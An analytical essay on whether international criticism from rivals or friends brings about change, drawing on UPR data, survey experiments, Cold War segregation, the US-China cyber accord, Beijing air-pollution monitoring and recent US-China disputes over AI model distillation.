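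The count is also rough. Governments tend to describe everything they have done and private organisations tend to describe what remains to be done, so a country's result depends on who answered. All four kinds of respondent sent comments on Kenya, but only private organisations did so for the United States. "Partly implemented" meant that a government had taken some action, whether that was a serious reform or only a leaflet. UPR Info acknowledges most of this, but argues that the overall picture is reliable because the sample is large and an earlier count gave similar results.

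A state's refusal can also be a poor guide to what it will do. In February 2009 Australia and Canada recommended that China reduce the number of crimes punishable by death. China did not accept, but two years later it abolished the death penalty for 13 economic crimes, cutting the number of capital crimes from 68 to 55. The critics may deserve little credit, since Gruffydd-Jones presents evidence that anger among the Chinese public drove reforms to the death penalty. Also in February 2009, Denmark asked Canada, a fellow NATO member, to reconsider its opposition to the UN declaration on indigenous peoples. Canada declined, but endorsed the declaration in November 2010.

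The acceptance figures exaggerate the friends' advantage if governments sometimes reject a rival's recommendation in public and later carry it out, and sometimes accept a friend's and then do nothing. UPR Info's count can't show whether this happens, because it breaks results down by region, issue, type of action and acceptance, but not by how close the critic was to the target. The original records name the government behind each recommendation, so a researcher could combine them with UPR Info's results to check.

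Governments also seem to accept recommendations without much of a plan for carrying them out. UPR Info (2026) was still urging them to use the formal adoption of their review to set out priorities, timelines and coordination for the recommendations they had accepted.

The friendship estimates have a similar problem, since states that vote alike may simply want similar things. A fixed effect for each pair of states would remove any lasting similarity in what they want and leave only changes in the relationship over time.

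Terman and Voeten rightly called it "impossible" to include pair effects with their data, in which no pair of states appeared more than twice. Several recommendations made at one review don't help, because the relationship is the same for all of them. A pair was informative only if the critic spoke at both reviews and the relationship changed noticeably in the few years between them, so almost nothing would have been left to compare. The fourth cycle is now under way and many pairs have three or four reviews, so the analysis would be worth trying. It still wouldn't separate friendship from content if states start asking for easier things as they become friendlier.

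### When the charge matters more than the critic

The most direct challenge to the friendship view comes from outside human rights, in research on the Paris Agreement, which relies on criticism instead of penalties. Tingley and Tomz ran four survey experiments on how Americans would react to such criticism. All participants read about a future in which the United States had joined the agreement and pledged to cut its carbon emissions by 25 percent.

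In the first experiment, run in 2018, 2,884 people read that the government then did nothing, passed laws that would cut emissions by 5 percent, or passed laws that would meet the pledge. Half of them also read that many countries had said the United States should be ashamed of itself. The table shows the percentage who approved of what the government had done.

| What the government did | No foreign shaming | Foreign shaming |
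|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 | 16 |
| Cut emissions by 5 percent | 64 | 42 |
| Cut emissions by 25 percent | 73 | 70 |

Shaming lowered approval of the government by 22 points when it had kept part of its promise, but had almost no effect when it had kept all or none of it. Tingley and Tomz had expected this. Most people already disapproved of doing nothing, so foreign criticism added little to what they already thought, and a government that had kept its word could dismiss the criticism. People were less sure what to think of partial compliance, so criticism could change their opinion. Without shaming, moving from partial to full compliance would raise approval by 9 points. If other countries criticised the government only when it fell short, the same move would raise approval by about 30 points.

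Shaming cut approval of the half-measure by 24 points among Democrats and by 15 among Republicans, who were less keen on climate policy to begin with. The only sign of backlash was a 5-point rise in approval among Republicans who read that foreigners had criticised the government even though it had met its pledge.

In two further experiments, the American government replied to the shaming. When it admitted that its critics were right and promised to do more, it lost 8 points from being shamed instead of 22. When it told other countries not to meddle and accused them of trying to hurt or control the United States, it lost 16. On average, then, defiance reduced the damage less than an apology did, which is evidence against the idea that leaders defy foreigners because it is popular. But defiance reduced the damage among Republicans and Independents and backfired among Democrats, so a president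 who cared mainly about Republican voters could still have benefited from it.

In January 2021, Tingley and Tomz varied which countries did the shaming. The government always cut emissions by 5 percent, and the shaming came from many countries, many American allies alone, many non-allies alone, or both allies and non-allies. Approval fell by 13 to 19 points in every version, and shaming by allies did not lower it significantly more than shaming by non-allies.

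This is good evidence that criticism can work without friendship, at least on climate and with the American public, but weaker evidence that rivalry doesn't matter. Participants could imagine the non-allies as Switzerland or as China. The criticism also came from many countries at once, which makes it hard to dismiss as one enemy's malice. In Gruffydd-Jones's Chinese experiment, by contrast, the criticism came from a single named rival. Like the Israeli experiment, the American one did not test whether a government fears losing a valued partner.

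The content of the criticism also made it unusually strong. The United States had promised to meet a numerical target and had missed it. Most participants supported some action on climate, and nobody was attacking a custom or a religion. Tingley and Tomz, citing Terman and Byun, suggest that shaming may work differently where critics demand reforms that threaten the criticized state's sovereignty.

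In another experiment, reported in *Catching flies with vinegar or honey?*, Egel (2025) asked people whether their government should join a hypothetical treaty banning explosive weapons. Praise from other countries raised support for joining, but shaming had no effect. Unlike in the climate experiments, the country had broken no promise, because it had never joined the treaty, so it had less to be ashamed of. Weapons also bear on national security. Either way, the difference between praise and shaming came from what foreign countries said, regardless of which countries said it.

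Friends also praise more than rivals do, which complicates the comparison between them. If years of praise from a friend make the public more receptive, the friend's occasional rebuke may succeed partly because of that praise. That would be an effect of friendship in a sense, but a rival could try to copy it by giving praise when it was deserved. Egel's comparison doesn't show whether a rival's praise would be welcome or would look suspicious.

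### The critic's own record

Critics who break the rules themselves ought to be less convincing, and Terman and Voeten found some support for this. The acceptance rate for recommendations rose by 4 percentage points for each one-point improvement in the critic's record on physical abuse relative to the target's, and by 5 points for the most demanding recommendations. They take this as a sign that states such as Canada and Norway have a credibility of their own, although they think strategic ties matter at least as much.

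The estimate doesn't really support that reading, because with fixed effects the 4 points reflect only critics or targets whose records changed during the few years the data cover. Norway's fixed effect absorbs the benefit of its long-standing reputation, which might be much larger than 4 points. The comparison with strategic ties is unfair for the same reason.

Tingley and Tomz propose an experiment that would test credibility directly by varying whether the critics had kept their own climate commitments. They also suggest that countries may listen more to their economic peers than to much richer or poorer ones.

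Independent experts may not provide a neutral standard to compare with criticism from governments. *When the targets are members and donors* (2019) examined reviews by the UN's Committee Against Torture and found that states which voted with the United States in the General Assembly received more favourable ones. Those states may have tortured less, though the result held up in several versions of the analysis. A researcher who used the committee's findings to judge whether a charge was fair might build some of the influence of friendship into that measure.

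### What the critic can withhold

Leverage may explain why targets listen to their arms suppliers. Aid is a harder case because a government may condemn a regime and still fund it. Lebovic and Voeten (2009) argue in *The Cost of Shame* that governments would in principle like to see violators punished, but each has little reason to cut its own aid because it would lose influence and other donors may step in. International lenders such as the World Bank could punish violators for them.

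On their account, lenders learned from a condemnation by the old UN Human Rights Commission that a state had a bad record and too few supporters to block the vote. The lack of supporters indicated that the state had little power, so a lender could treat it more harshly without upsetting many of its own members. If that is right, criticism can hurt a state that doesn't care what any particular critic thinks, because a third party that controls the money is watching.

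That supports the leverage view, but friendship also mattered here, because the target's friends could have shielded it without ever commenting on its conduct. Terman and Voeten also cite research arguing that the effect of shaming on aid depends on the political relationship between donor and recipient. A donor that values the recipient can overlook a condemnation that would lead it to cut aid to a less useful state.

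A later study, *UN Human Rights Shaming and Foreign Aid Allocation* (2021), suggests that UN condemnation has limited effects on what donors do. When the Human Rights Council, the Commission's successor, shamed a country, Western donors sent more aid through private organisations, especially when the media covered the case, but they did not cut aid to the government. A ruler who saw this would conclude that condemnation was embarrassing but not much of a financial risk. The expected loss from ignoring critics, *E* in the earlier rule, would be small even when the critics were rich.

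### How a study could separate them

A researcher would need a demand that is the same whether a friend or a rival makes it. Ratifying a particular human rights treaty is about the closest real example. Ratification has a date, and nobody has to judge how thoroughly a government did it. The critic's credibility is also easy to measure, by checking whether the critic has ratified the treaty itself. Terman and Voeten propose ratifications as an outcome for later research.

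The researcher would list every state that had not ratified by the time of its review and record who asked it to ratify. The useful comparison is between critics that are friends of the state but have no leverage over it and critics that have leverage but are not friends.

| Who asks for ratification | If friendship matters | If leverage matters |
|---|---|---|
| A state that votes like the target and supplies it with no arms or aid | More ratifications | No change |
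| A state that votes differently but supplies it with arms or aid | No change | More ratifications |

The outcome would be whether the state ratified before its next review. Cases like Sierra Leone's, where ratification had probably already begun, would have to be excluded.

Friends would still choose when to speak, but the UN decides the order of reviews by lot. Terman and Voeten estimate that a government is about 4 percentage points more likely to speak at a review in years when it is under review itself, compared with an average of 25 percent. They found no sign that such governments were more lenient. The lottery therefore leads some friends to speak for reasons unrelated to the target, and a researcher could check whether targets ratified more often when that happened. Because the effect is small, the test would need data from every cycle and might still be inconclusive.

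Treaties are a special case because a government can ratify one and ignore it. For other demands, researchers would have to rely on counts of implementation. *The Universal Periodic Review* (2026) includes two such counts for the first cycle, one covering 165 countries and the other 74, so researchers could at least check one set of judgements against the other. Ideally, the people judging implementation would not know which state had made a recommendation or whether the target had accepted it.

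A survey experiment would give more control. Each participant would read that an ally, a neutral state or a rival had criticised their government. The researchers would separately vary how much the critic asked for, how well it documented the charge, whether it followed the same rule itself, and whether it could withhold something the country needed. A control group would read no criticism. The text would have to state the critic's leverage, because people who read only that the critic is an ally will assume that trade or protection is at stake.

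Such an experiment would need about 1,570 people for each critic, or 4,700 for all three, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference between criticism from an ally and from a rival. Detecting whether leverage widens that difference by another 5 points would take four times as many, nearly 19,000. The largest of the Paris experiments had fewer than 3,000. Asking each person to judge several scenarios would reduce the number needed, but some people would then guess what the researchers were testing.

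## When a rival's criticism has been followed by change

Few researchers say outright that a rival's criticism can never work. Drezner expects rivals to win small concessions, and in Terman and Voeten's data governments accept many recommendations from states that usually vote against them. Even if a rival's criticism mostly angers people and makes concessions look weak, one clear case in which it led to change would show that it can work. Three possible cases are Soviet propaganda about racial segregation in the United States, American charges that China stole commercial secrets by hacking, and the air-pollution readings that the American embassy in Beijing published.

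In all three cases the target changed at least some of what the rival had criticized. Each target also had other reasons to change, so it is hard to judge how much the criticism contributed.

### Soviet propaganda and American segregation

After the Second World War the Soviet press often wrote about racism in the United States. In *Desegregation as a Cold War Imperative*, Dudziak (1988) used State Department records to show that American officials took this coverage seriously. In August 1946 the embassy in Moscow sent home a translation of an article from the periodical *Trud* about lynchings and the near-slavery of Black farm workers in the South. By 1949 the embassy listed racism as a main theme of Soviet propaganda about the United States. Much of what the Soviet press described had happened. For example, American newspapers had also reported that a mob in Monroe, Georgia, had murdered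 four Black people.

The Soviet government made few specific demands. In 1947 the NAACP, the leading Black civil rights organisation, petitioned the United Nations over the treatment of Black Americans. The Soviet Union proposed an investigation, which the UN Commission on Human Rights rejected. In 1949 a Soviet delegate said that the General Assembly must condemn racial discrimination in the United States. An American embassy official in Moscow thought none of this came from a wish to help Black Americans, and he was probably right. In Terman's theory, criticism from such a critic should have almost no influence.

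At first the United States answered mostly with public relations and counter-accusations. The State Department sponsored Black speakers on foreign tours, and embassy staff in Ceylon planned to write about the island's own caste system. Officials also tried to silence William Patterson of the left-wing Civil Rights Congress, who in 1951 submitted a petition to the UN accusing the American government of genocide against Black Americans. The embassy in Paris asked him to surrender his passport, and officials seized it when he returned home.

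But the Truman administration also tried to change the law. Congress would not pass its civil rights bills, so it turned to the Supreme Court, where the Justice Department filed briefs supporting Black litigants:

- In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), on agreements that barred the sale of homes to Black buyers, the brief quoted Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, on the harm that discrimination did to foreign relations.
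- In *Henderson v. United States* (1950), on segregated railway dining cars, it quoted Soviet publications and the speeches of Soviet and Polish delegates at the UN.
- In *Brown v. Board of Education*, on segregated schools, it gave nearly two pages to a statement by Acheson, who was by then Secretary of State.

Each time, the US Supreme Court ruled for the side the department supported. In *Brown*, on 17 May 1954, it held that segregation in public schools was unconstitutional. The Voice of America, the government's foreign broadcaster, sent the news to Eastern Europe within an hour.

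The evidence that foreign criticism influenced the administration is good, because much of it comes from internal messages, where officials had less reason to write for show. The evidence that it influenced the Court is much weaker. The *Brown* opinion does not mention foreign policy, and Dudziak makes no claim about why the justices voted as they did.

The administration also had domestic reasons to act. White mobs and police had attacked Black veterans returning from the war, which led to large protests. The NAACP had been fighting segregation in the courts for years. Before the 1948 election, Truman's adviser Clark Clifford told him to go as far as he could on minority rights, because otherwise Black voters might turn to the Republicans. The historian Barton Bernstein argued that a few government lawyers were responsible for the briefs and that the administration didn't stop them. Dudziak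 replies that Attorney General Tom Clark took the unusual step of signing the *Shelley* brief, and that a later attorney general argued *Henderson* in person. She treats foreign policy as one critical factor among several, which seems about right.

The Cold War could also make concessions harder. Many segregationists claimed that they too were fighting communism. When a Virginia court sentenced seven Black men to death for raping a white woman, communists helped organise protests in the United States and abroad. Dudziak cites research concluding that the governor refused clemency partly because he didn't want to seem swayed by radicals. This closely resembles the fear of "kowtowing", although here the rival's supporters were mostly Americans.

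The law changed before practice did. Most Southern school districts remained segregated for years after *Brown*, and Georgia's governor, Herman Talmadge, said the decision had made the Constitution "a mere scrap of paper". The ruling brought foreign praise long before many children changed schools. A government that reforms because of how it looks abroad has most reason to fix what foreigners notice. The *Brown* brief accordingly dwelt on Washington, where foreign diplomats saw segregation and sometimes experienced it.

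### American charges of commercial cyber theft

In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant published a report tracing thefts of data from more than 140 organisations to a Chinese army unit in Shanghai. The next month President Obama's national security adviser, Tom Donilon, publicly asked China to recognise the problem, investigate and stop the theft, and discuss rules for conduct online. The United States objected to a state stealing companies' secrets to help their competitors, but not to spying as such, since it spied too.

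China denied the charge. That June, Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed how extensively the United States monitored foreign communications, which gave China a strong reply. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese officers with hacking six American targets, including Westinghouse and US Steel. China called the charges fabricated and suspended a joint working group on cyber issues. At that point, the indictments looked like a failure.

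The United States increased the pressure in April 2015, when Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on foreign hackers and on companies that profited from their thefts. In the weeks before President Xi Jinping's state visit that September, newspapers reported that the administration was preparing to use the order against Chinese companies. Xi sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington for talks. On 25 September the two presidents announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support online theft of trade secrets to give its companies an advantage. Xi did not admit that China had ever done this. Soon afterwards China accepted the same principle in a joint statement with the United Kingdom and in a G20 statement, so it had now made the promise to many governments besides its rival.

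Whether China's conduct changed is less clear. In June 2016 FireEye, which had bought Mandiant, reported that intrusions by groups it believed to be based in China had fallen by about 90 percent in two years. Much of the decline came before the accord. That timing is consistent with the indictments having worked even while China was denouncing them, but also with the effects of Xi's army reorganisation and crackdown on corruption, which would have made it harder for officers to hack companies for private profit. The hackers may also have become harder to detect, and FireEye could count only the intrusions it found.

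By 2018 the United States was accusing China of breaking the accord. That November, Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond its terms, though he accepted that attacks had dropped sharply after 2015. In December the Justice Department charged two men whom it linked to China's civilian intelligence ministry with stealing data from companies around the world. China again denied the accusations. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so the United States had more reason to make accusations and China had less to gain from restraint. One plausible reading is that the army hacked companies less for a few years, and that civilian agencies later took over and hacked more carefully.

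The accord is a counterexample to the idea that public charges by a rival can only harden the target. But it is a poor example of criticism working by itself, because the threat of sanctions came so close to the summit. Drezner's theory would predict a limited concession under threat of sanctions. China could also announce the concession easily, because it was promising not to do something it said it had never done, and the United States made the same promise.

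### The embassy's air-pollution readings in Beijing

In 2008 the American embassy in Beijing put an air monitor on its roof and began publishing hourly readings on Twitter. The monitor measured PM2.5, particles less than 2.5 micrometres across, which are small enough to get deep into the lungs. The city government published figures for larger particles and often described the air as much cleaner than the embassy did.

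The United States made no demands and said the readings were for Americans living in the city. This is therefore a borderline case of shaming, although the readings embarrassed China and it treated their publication as unfriendly. According to a leaked American cable, Chinese diplomats complained privately in 2009 that the conflicting figures would confuse the public, and asked the embassy to stop publishing its readings so widely.

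During heavy smog in the autumn of 2011, Chinese internet users compared the two sets of figures. The property developer Pan Shiyi asked his millions of followers on the social media site Weibo whether the government should adopt a PM2.5 standard, and respondents overwhelmingly said yes. In January 2012 Beijing began publishing its own PM2.5 readings, and in February the central government approved national standards that included PM2.5.

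China made its strongest public objection only after it had done most of what the readings implied it should do. In June 2012 Wu Xiaoqing, a vice-minister for the environment, said that embassies which published air data were breaching diplomatic conventions and Chinese rules, and should stop. The American embassy continued to publish. Because China had already made most of the changes, it could criticise the embassies without defending its old policy.

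The air improved later. In 2013, after an even worse winter of smog, the government ordered a 25 percent cut in PM2.5 in the region around Beijing by 2017. The city's annual average fell from about 90 micrograms per cubic metre in 2013 to 58 in 2017. The embassy had given people a number to quote against the official one, but it can't take much credit for the improvement. Residents could see and smell the smog, and the environment ministry had been revising its standards before the argument became public.

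The evidence from other cities is better, because American embassies and consulates around the world later installed monitors too. Jha and La Nauze (2022), in *US Embassy air-quality tweets led to global health benefits*, used satellite measurements to compare cities before and after they got a monitor with cities that had none, and found that the monitors reduced PM2.5 by 2 to 4 micrograms per cubic metre. Even a reduction of 4 would be only about an eighth of Beijing's improvement between 2013 and 2017.

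This is the strongest causal evidence in the three cases because it draws on many cities and a comparison group. Still, the embassies might have tended to choose cities where pollution was about to become a political issue. And an average across friendly and unfriendly countries can't show whether rivals responded as friends did. Splitting the cities by their governments' affinity with the United States would test this. If the effect were the same in both groups, it would suggest the critic's identity matters little when the criticism is only a measurement.

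### Why other audiences can do what the rival can't

A rival usually has little goodwill to withdraw, but other governments hear its criticism too, and the target may value its relations with them. In the earlier rule, a target concedes when the loss from ignoring the critic (*E*) exceeds the cost of the change (*C*) plus that of later demands (*F*). With an audience, the loss has two parts:

E = loss from the rival + losses from everyone else

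Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the target would lose 0.5 by ignoring the rival, 0.3 from each of 20 other governments cooling slightly toward it, and 5 by making the change. Then *E* is 0.5 + (20 × 0.3), or 6.5, and the target concedes as long as *F* is below 1.5. The rival supplied less than a tenth of the pressure, and may have supplied none if the others would have learned the facts without it.

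*F* may also be smaller when other audiences are watching, because the target can say that it is responding to them. In its 1947 report, for example, Truman's committee on civil rights said that the international reason for reform was to earn the good opinion of the rest of the world, not to win the approval of "our totalitarian critics".

American diplomats made the same distinction. Dudziak found that when they reported on foreign newspapers, they usually noted each paper's politics and often questioned the motives of left-wing critics. When Helen Vlachos, who wrote for a conservative Greek newspaper, criticised American racism, the embassy in Athens told Washington that she was a friend of the United States giving her honest reaction. A Dutch official told the embassy in The Hague in 1950 that communists grossly exaggerated American racism, but that the truth was bad enough to give their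 lies a solid foundation.

Other countries could also apply pressure in small ways. In 1947 a hotel in Biloxi, Mississippi, refused to let Haiti's agriculture minister, François Georges, stay or eat with the other guests at a conference his American hosts had invited him to. Haiti's ambassador warned that his government might decline all invitations to conferences in places where its delegates would face such treatment. After *Brown*, the American consul in Dakar wrote that school segregation had damaged American prestige among Africans there more than anything else.

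This case fits Terman's theory fairly well, then, because the critics whom American officials found most credible were friends. The Soviet Union still mattered in two ways. It kept the subject in the news and on the UN's agenda, and it gave disappointed countries an alternative to the United States. Because the two were competing for influence in Asia and Africa, losing goodwill there did the United States more harm than it would have without a rival. This competition could add to the pressure on the United States even if nobody believed Soviet criticism.

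Foreign criticism does not always persuade governments. By January 1947, Britons had sent the American embassy in London 302 letters and petitions about two 14-year-old Black boys whom a Mississippi court had sentenced to death, and three members of parliament had telegraphed Truman. But the British foreign secretary declined to intervene, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the cases. Truman cared about opinion in London, but the governor of Mississippi had much less reason to, and he refused clemency.

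### Whether third parties believe a rival

Whether a rival's criticism works through other audiences depends on how they react to the accusation. In *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States*, Chaudoin and Lim (2025) tested this in October 2024 on 6,742 people in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey. They call these countries "swing states" because none consistently sides with the West or its opponents. A country like Norway will support sanctions on Russia anyway, so an accusation has little room to change public opinion there.

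Everyone in the experiment read that Russia had invaded Ukraine in 2022. One group read nothing more. A second also read that the United States had accused Russian leaders of war crimes, and a third read the same accusation from the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for such crimes. Participants had already said how likely they thought it was that Russia had broken the laws of war, and how much they trusted each accuser. They then judged whether Russian leaders had committed war crimes and whether their own government should impose sanctions or help Ukraine.

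Chaudoin and Lim expected the same accusation to move people in opposite directions, for reasons that need not involve anger. Let π be how likely a person thinks it is that the accused is guilty, and σ how often she thinks the accuser is right. After hearing the accusation, she should believe in guilt with probability

πσ / (πσ + (1 − π)(1 − σ))

If a person is 60 percent confident that an accusation is true before she hears it, and she thinks the accuser is right 80 percent of the time, hearing it raises her confidence to 86 percent. Her confidence stays at 60 percent if she thinks the accuser is right half the time, and falls to 50 percent if she thinks the accuser is right only 40 percent of the time. On this account, backlash happens when people treat an accusation as evidence that the opposite is true.

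The formula assumes that an unreliable accuser is as likely to clear the guilty as to accuse the innocent. But if people expect a rival to accuse its enemies regardless of what those enemies do, its accusations should not change people's beliefs. Explaining why beliefs fall may still require the resentment that Gruffydd-Jones described in China.

Overall, the American accusation backfired, making people less likely to believe that Russia had committed war crimes and less willing to support sanctions. The ICC's accusation had almost no overall effect on beliefs about guilt, because it persuaded some people and made others more doubtful. The table shows the change in belief, on a 100-point scale, in the two groups for which the model's predictions are sharpest.

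| Before the accusation, the participants | Accusation by the ICC | Accusation by the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Doubted Russia's guilt and trusted the accuser | +2.8 | −0.3 |
| Thought Russia guilty and distrusted the accuser | −3.0 | −4.4 |

The ICC's effects were modest. Neither of the two in the table was quite statistically significant by the usual standard, although the difference between them clearly was. Among people who trusted the court and doubted Russia's guilt, the ICC's accusation also raised support for military and non-military aid to Ukraine by about 0.2 points each on a five-point scale.

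The American result in the top row is the most discouraging for a rival that hopes to recruit third parties. These people trusted the United States more than most of their fellow citizens and still had room to change their minds, yet the accusation had no effect. Trust here is relative, however, because Chaudoin and Lim divided people at the midpoint for their own country, and average trust in the United States was 68 out of 100 in India but only 36 in Turkey. A Turk who thought the United States rather untrustworthy could therefore count as trusting, and an Indian who thought fairly well of it as distrusting.

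Accusing Russia also changed trust in the accusers. Trust in the United States fell by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, and trust in the ICC rose by about 1.8. If such changes lasted and added up, each American accusation would be less effective than the last, and each ICC accusation more effective. But the researchers measured trust only moments after people had read one sentence, so it is too early to assume that the changes last or add up.

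Chaudoin and Lim conclude that the United States would do better to work through international organisations. The advice is reasonable, but they didn't test it. No participant read that the United States had supported the ICC's accusation, and such support might have damaged the court's credibility more than it helped the American case. Working through the ICC would also be awkward, since the United States imposed sanctions on it in 2025 after it issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. And the experiment can't show whether the ICC did better because it is a court or because it isn't the United States. Including an accusation from Switzerland or Brazil would have helped to separate these explanations.

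The segregation case may differ because third parties didn't need to trust the Soviet Union. They had American newspapers, news agencies and the experiences of their own visitors. People in the swing states had to judge a distant war from a single sentence. A rival's accusation should be more persuasive when its audience can check it.

### What the target gains by answering back

The target can also appeal to the audience. *Does defiance work?* (2026) reports survey experiments on how Americans reacted when Japan or China rejected foreign criticism of its human rights record. Defiance increased American support for Japan, an ally, but not for China, a rival. So friendship seems to help a state when it rejects criticism as well as when it criticizes others.

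In the disputes that the experiments covered, China's defiance also weakened Americans' support for the local people claiming their rights. A government that can't win over a foreign public may still benefit if that public loses interest in its opponents. This matters because the route through third parties often requires pressure to continue after the target has refused. Foreign interest in American segregation was easier to sustain because Black Americans kept supplying foreign audiences with new evidence and arguments for years.

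### Why rivals criticise anyway

Even if American accusations often backfire abroad, American governments go on making them partly because voters at home are also an audience. Bassan-Nygate ran two survey experiments in the United States in 2022, with 1,200 and 3,000 participants. Participants read about an imaginary country that violated human rights, and some also read that the American government had condemned it at the UN. All of them read that the violations continued, so nobody could approve of the condemnation on the grounds that it had worked.

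Condemning the country raised approval of how the government had handled the matter from 3 to 5.3 on a seven-point scale in the first experiment, and by 1.4 points in the second. Participants also thought that a government that condemned others respected human rights more itself. They became slightly less opposed to torture in the United States, by 0.2 points in the first experiment, though this result was less consistent in the second. Bassan-Nygate suggests that people feel their country has earned some moral credit, which makes them more willing to excuse its own abuses.

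In the second experiment, participants who read that the country had security and economic ties with the United States rewarded criticism at least as much as those who read that it had none. This complicates the idea that governments spare their allies because speaking out would hurt their own interests. The harm appears to be to the relationship itself, and voters, at least when answering a survey, don't seem to mind it.

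These are large effects for survey experiments, but the experiments compared public condemnation with silence, a weak alternative. People might have approved just as much of private pressure or sanctions. Bassan-Nygate also found that governments which shamed more in the Universal Periodic Review tended to do better among voters, but this is a correlation, and popular governments may be more confident about criticising others.

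A government that benefits politically at home from a failed rebuke has less reason to find a messenger whom the target or third parties would trust. It may even prefer to deliver the criticism itself, since the credit goes to whoever is seen condemning the target.

### What the successful cases share

The three cases had some features in common, but fewer than one might hope.

| | Segregation | Cyber theft | Air pollution |
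|---|---|---|---|
| Could others check the charge without trusting the critic? | Yes, from American newspapers and visitors | Partly, from security companies | Yes, from other monitors and by looking outside |
| Did people in the target country already want the change? | Yes, Black activists and their supporters | Little sign of it | Yes, many city residents |
| Could the critic impose direct costs? | Hardly any | Yes, sanctions | No |
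| Could the target present the change as its own choice? | Yes, as a court's reading of the Constitution | Yes, as a mutual promise with no admission | Yes, as a national standard |

Outsiders could check all three charges to some extent, and each target could change without openly obeying its rival. The pressure seems to have worked in two ways. On segregation and air pollution, the rival's criticism strengthened people inside the country who already wanted reform. On cyber theft, China had no such movement, and the United States used sanctions. In each successful case, the rival had domestic allies or leverage.

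None of the three changes threatened the target's security or its government's hold on power, either. China could publish pollution figures without endangering Communist Party rule. The cases may therefore not apply to a technology that both governments regard as a source of national power.

The table can't show that these conditions are enough, because it includes only cases in which change followed. The charges about the two boys in Mississippi were easy to check, and the governor could have shown mercy because of their age, but he refused. The United States has also indicted Russian, Iranian and North Korean state hackers, and none of those governments then signed an accord like China's. Such failures probably far outnumber the successes.

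A single success is enough to refute the claim that a rival's criticism *cannot* help. *Brown* comes closest to showing this for criticism rather than threats, because the government's own records show it reacting to what foreigners said, though it is uncertain how much the Soviet Union added to what friendly countries would have said anyway. Hand-picked cases don't show how *often* a rival's criticism succeeds. If rivals made 500 serious criticisms and 2 percent of them worked, there would still be ten successes to write about, and someone who read only about those ten could easily believe that the method was a good one.

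A fairer test would start with the criticisms rather than the changes. A researcher could take every American indictment of foreign state hackers since 2014, or every Soviet complaint about the United States at the UN in the decade after the war, and record what the target did over the next five years, even if it did nothing. The researcher would also need to list, for comparison, complaints that friendly states made about the same conduct in the same years. For segregation, much of the material already exists in the embassy reports American diplomats filed whenever a foreign newspaper, friendly or not, wrote about race.

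## What the United States and China have said about each other's AI, and how each replied

Since 2025, American officials have mostly accused China of stealing American AI, and only sometimes of building unsafe AI. Chinese officials have mostly accused the United States of trying to hold China back.

Charges of theft and charges of unsafe practice need separating because complying with one does little about the other. A Chinese company that stopped copying American models could go on releasing dangerous ones. (The two can overlap. When Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, accused three Chinese companies of copying in February 2026, it argued that copied models may lack the safeguards of the originals.)

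### Charges that China steals American AI

Most of the theft charges concern distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. American companies were the first to make these charges. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, OpenAI said in early 2025 that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, and that it had investigated the Chinese company DeepSeek.

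The American government took up the charge in April 2026, when a White House memo accused China of "large-scale theft" of AI research, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026). In July, senior American officials reportedly said that they were considering sanctions on Chinese companies over distillation. In its reply of 27 July, reported in China Daily's *China calls on US to stop threatening sanctions against AI firms* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry said that the accusation had no basis in fact or law and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models had come out at around the same time as the leading American ones, though this timing doesn't rule out training on earlier American models. The ministry said that China would take "all necessary measures" to protect its interests,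 and called for more dialogue on AI.

Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the fullest version of the charge in an advisory published on 8 September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate technique, but objected that the Chinese companies had used networks of proxies to get round American companies' regional restrictions and terms of use.

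The agencies told American companies to look for suspicious accounts, alter the answers their models gave to suspected copiers, and share what they learned with one another. They asked nothing of China, and their only accusation against its government was that it probably knew about the copying.

The dates in one part of the charge are inconsistent. The agencies said that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models on American models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, while R1 had come out in January 2025. DeepSeek kept updating V3 during 2025, so the agencies may just have got the dates wrong, but such an error helps a target dismiss a charge.

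Two Chinese ministries replied the next day. Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, said she had not read the specific reports, attributed China's progress to the country's own efforts and called for cooperation. The Commerce Ministry was much harsher. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), it called the charges groundless and accused the United States of double standards and of seeking a monopoly on computing power. It offered "constructive and professional discussions", threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies, and promised no change.

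The ministry's denial was slippery, since it called the accusation baseless but also said that everyone distils. American companies do distil too. Engadget reports that Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output. But the agencies had not objected to distillation as such, and Xinhua's account of the reply doesn't mention the proxies. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* reports the ministry's better argument, that the United States was using its security agencies to serve private commercial interests. This argument is better because terms of use are a matter between a company and its customers.

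American officials also addressed Americans. On the day of the advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in Dallas that "the Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), which carried the Associated Press report, reports that four of the named companies did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

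China, which the United States had accused of stealing technology, made a similar accusation in return on 11 September. Michael Ellis, the deputy director of the CIA, had said publicly that his agency treated Chinese companies in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology as legitimate targets for espionage. Global Times' *China issues stern warning over US openly targeting of Chinese firms* reports that the Commerce Ministry demanded an end to the spying and threatened to punish it under Chinese law. It also quoted a 2014 American directive against collecting trade secrets to give American companies an advantage. Spying on a company doesn't violate that directive or the 2015 cyber accord unless the results go to its competitors. Still, Ellis's statement made the American complaint about stolen technology easier to dismiss.

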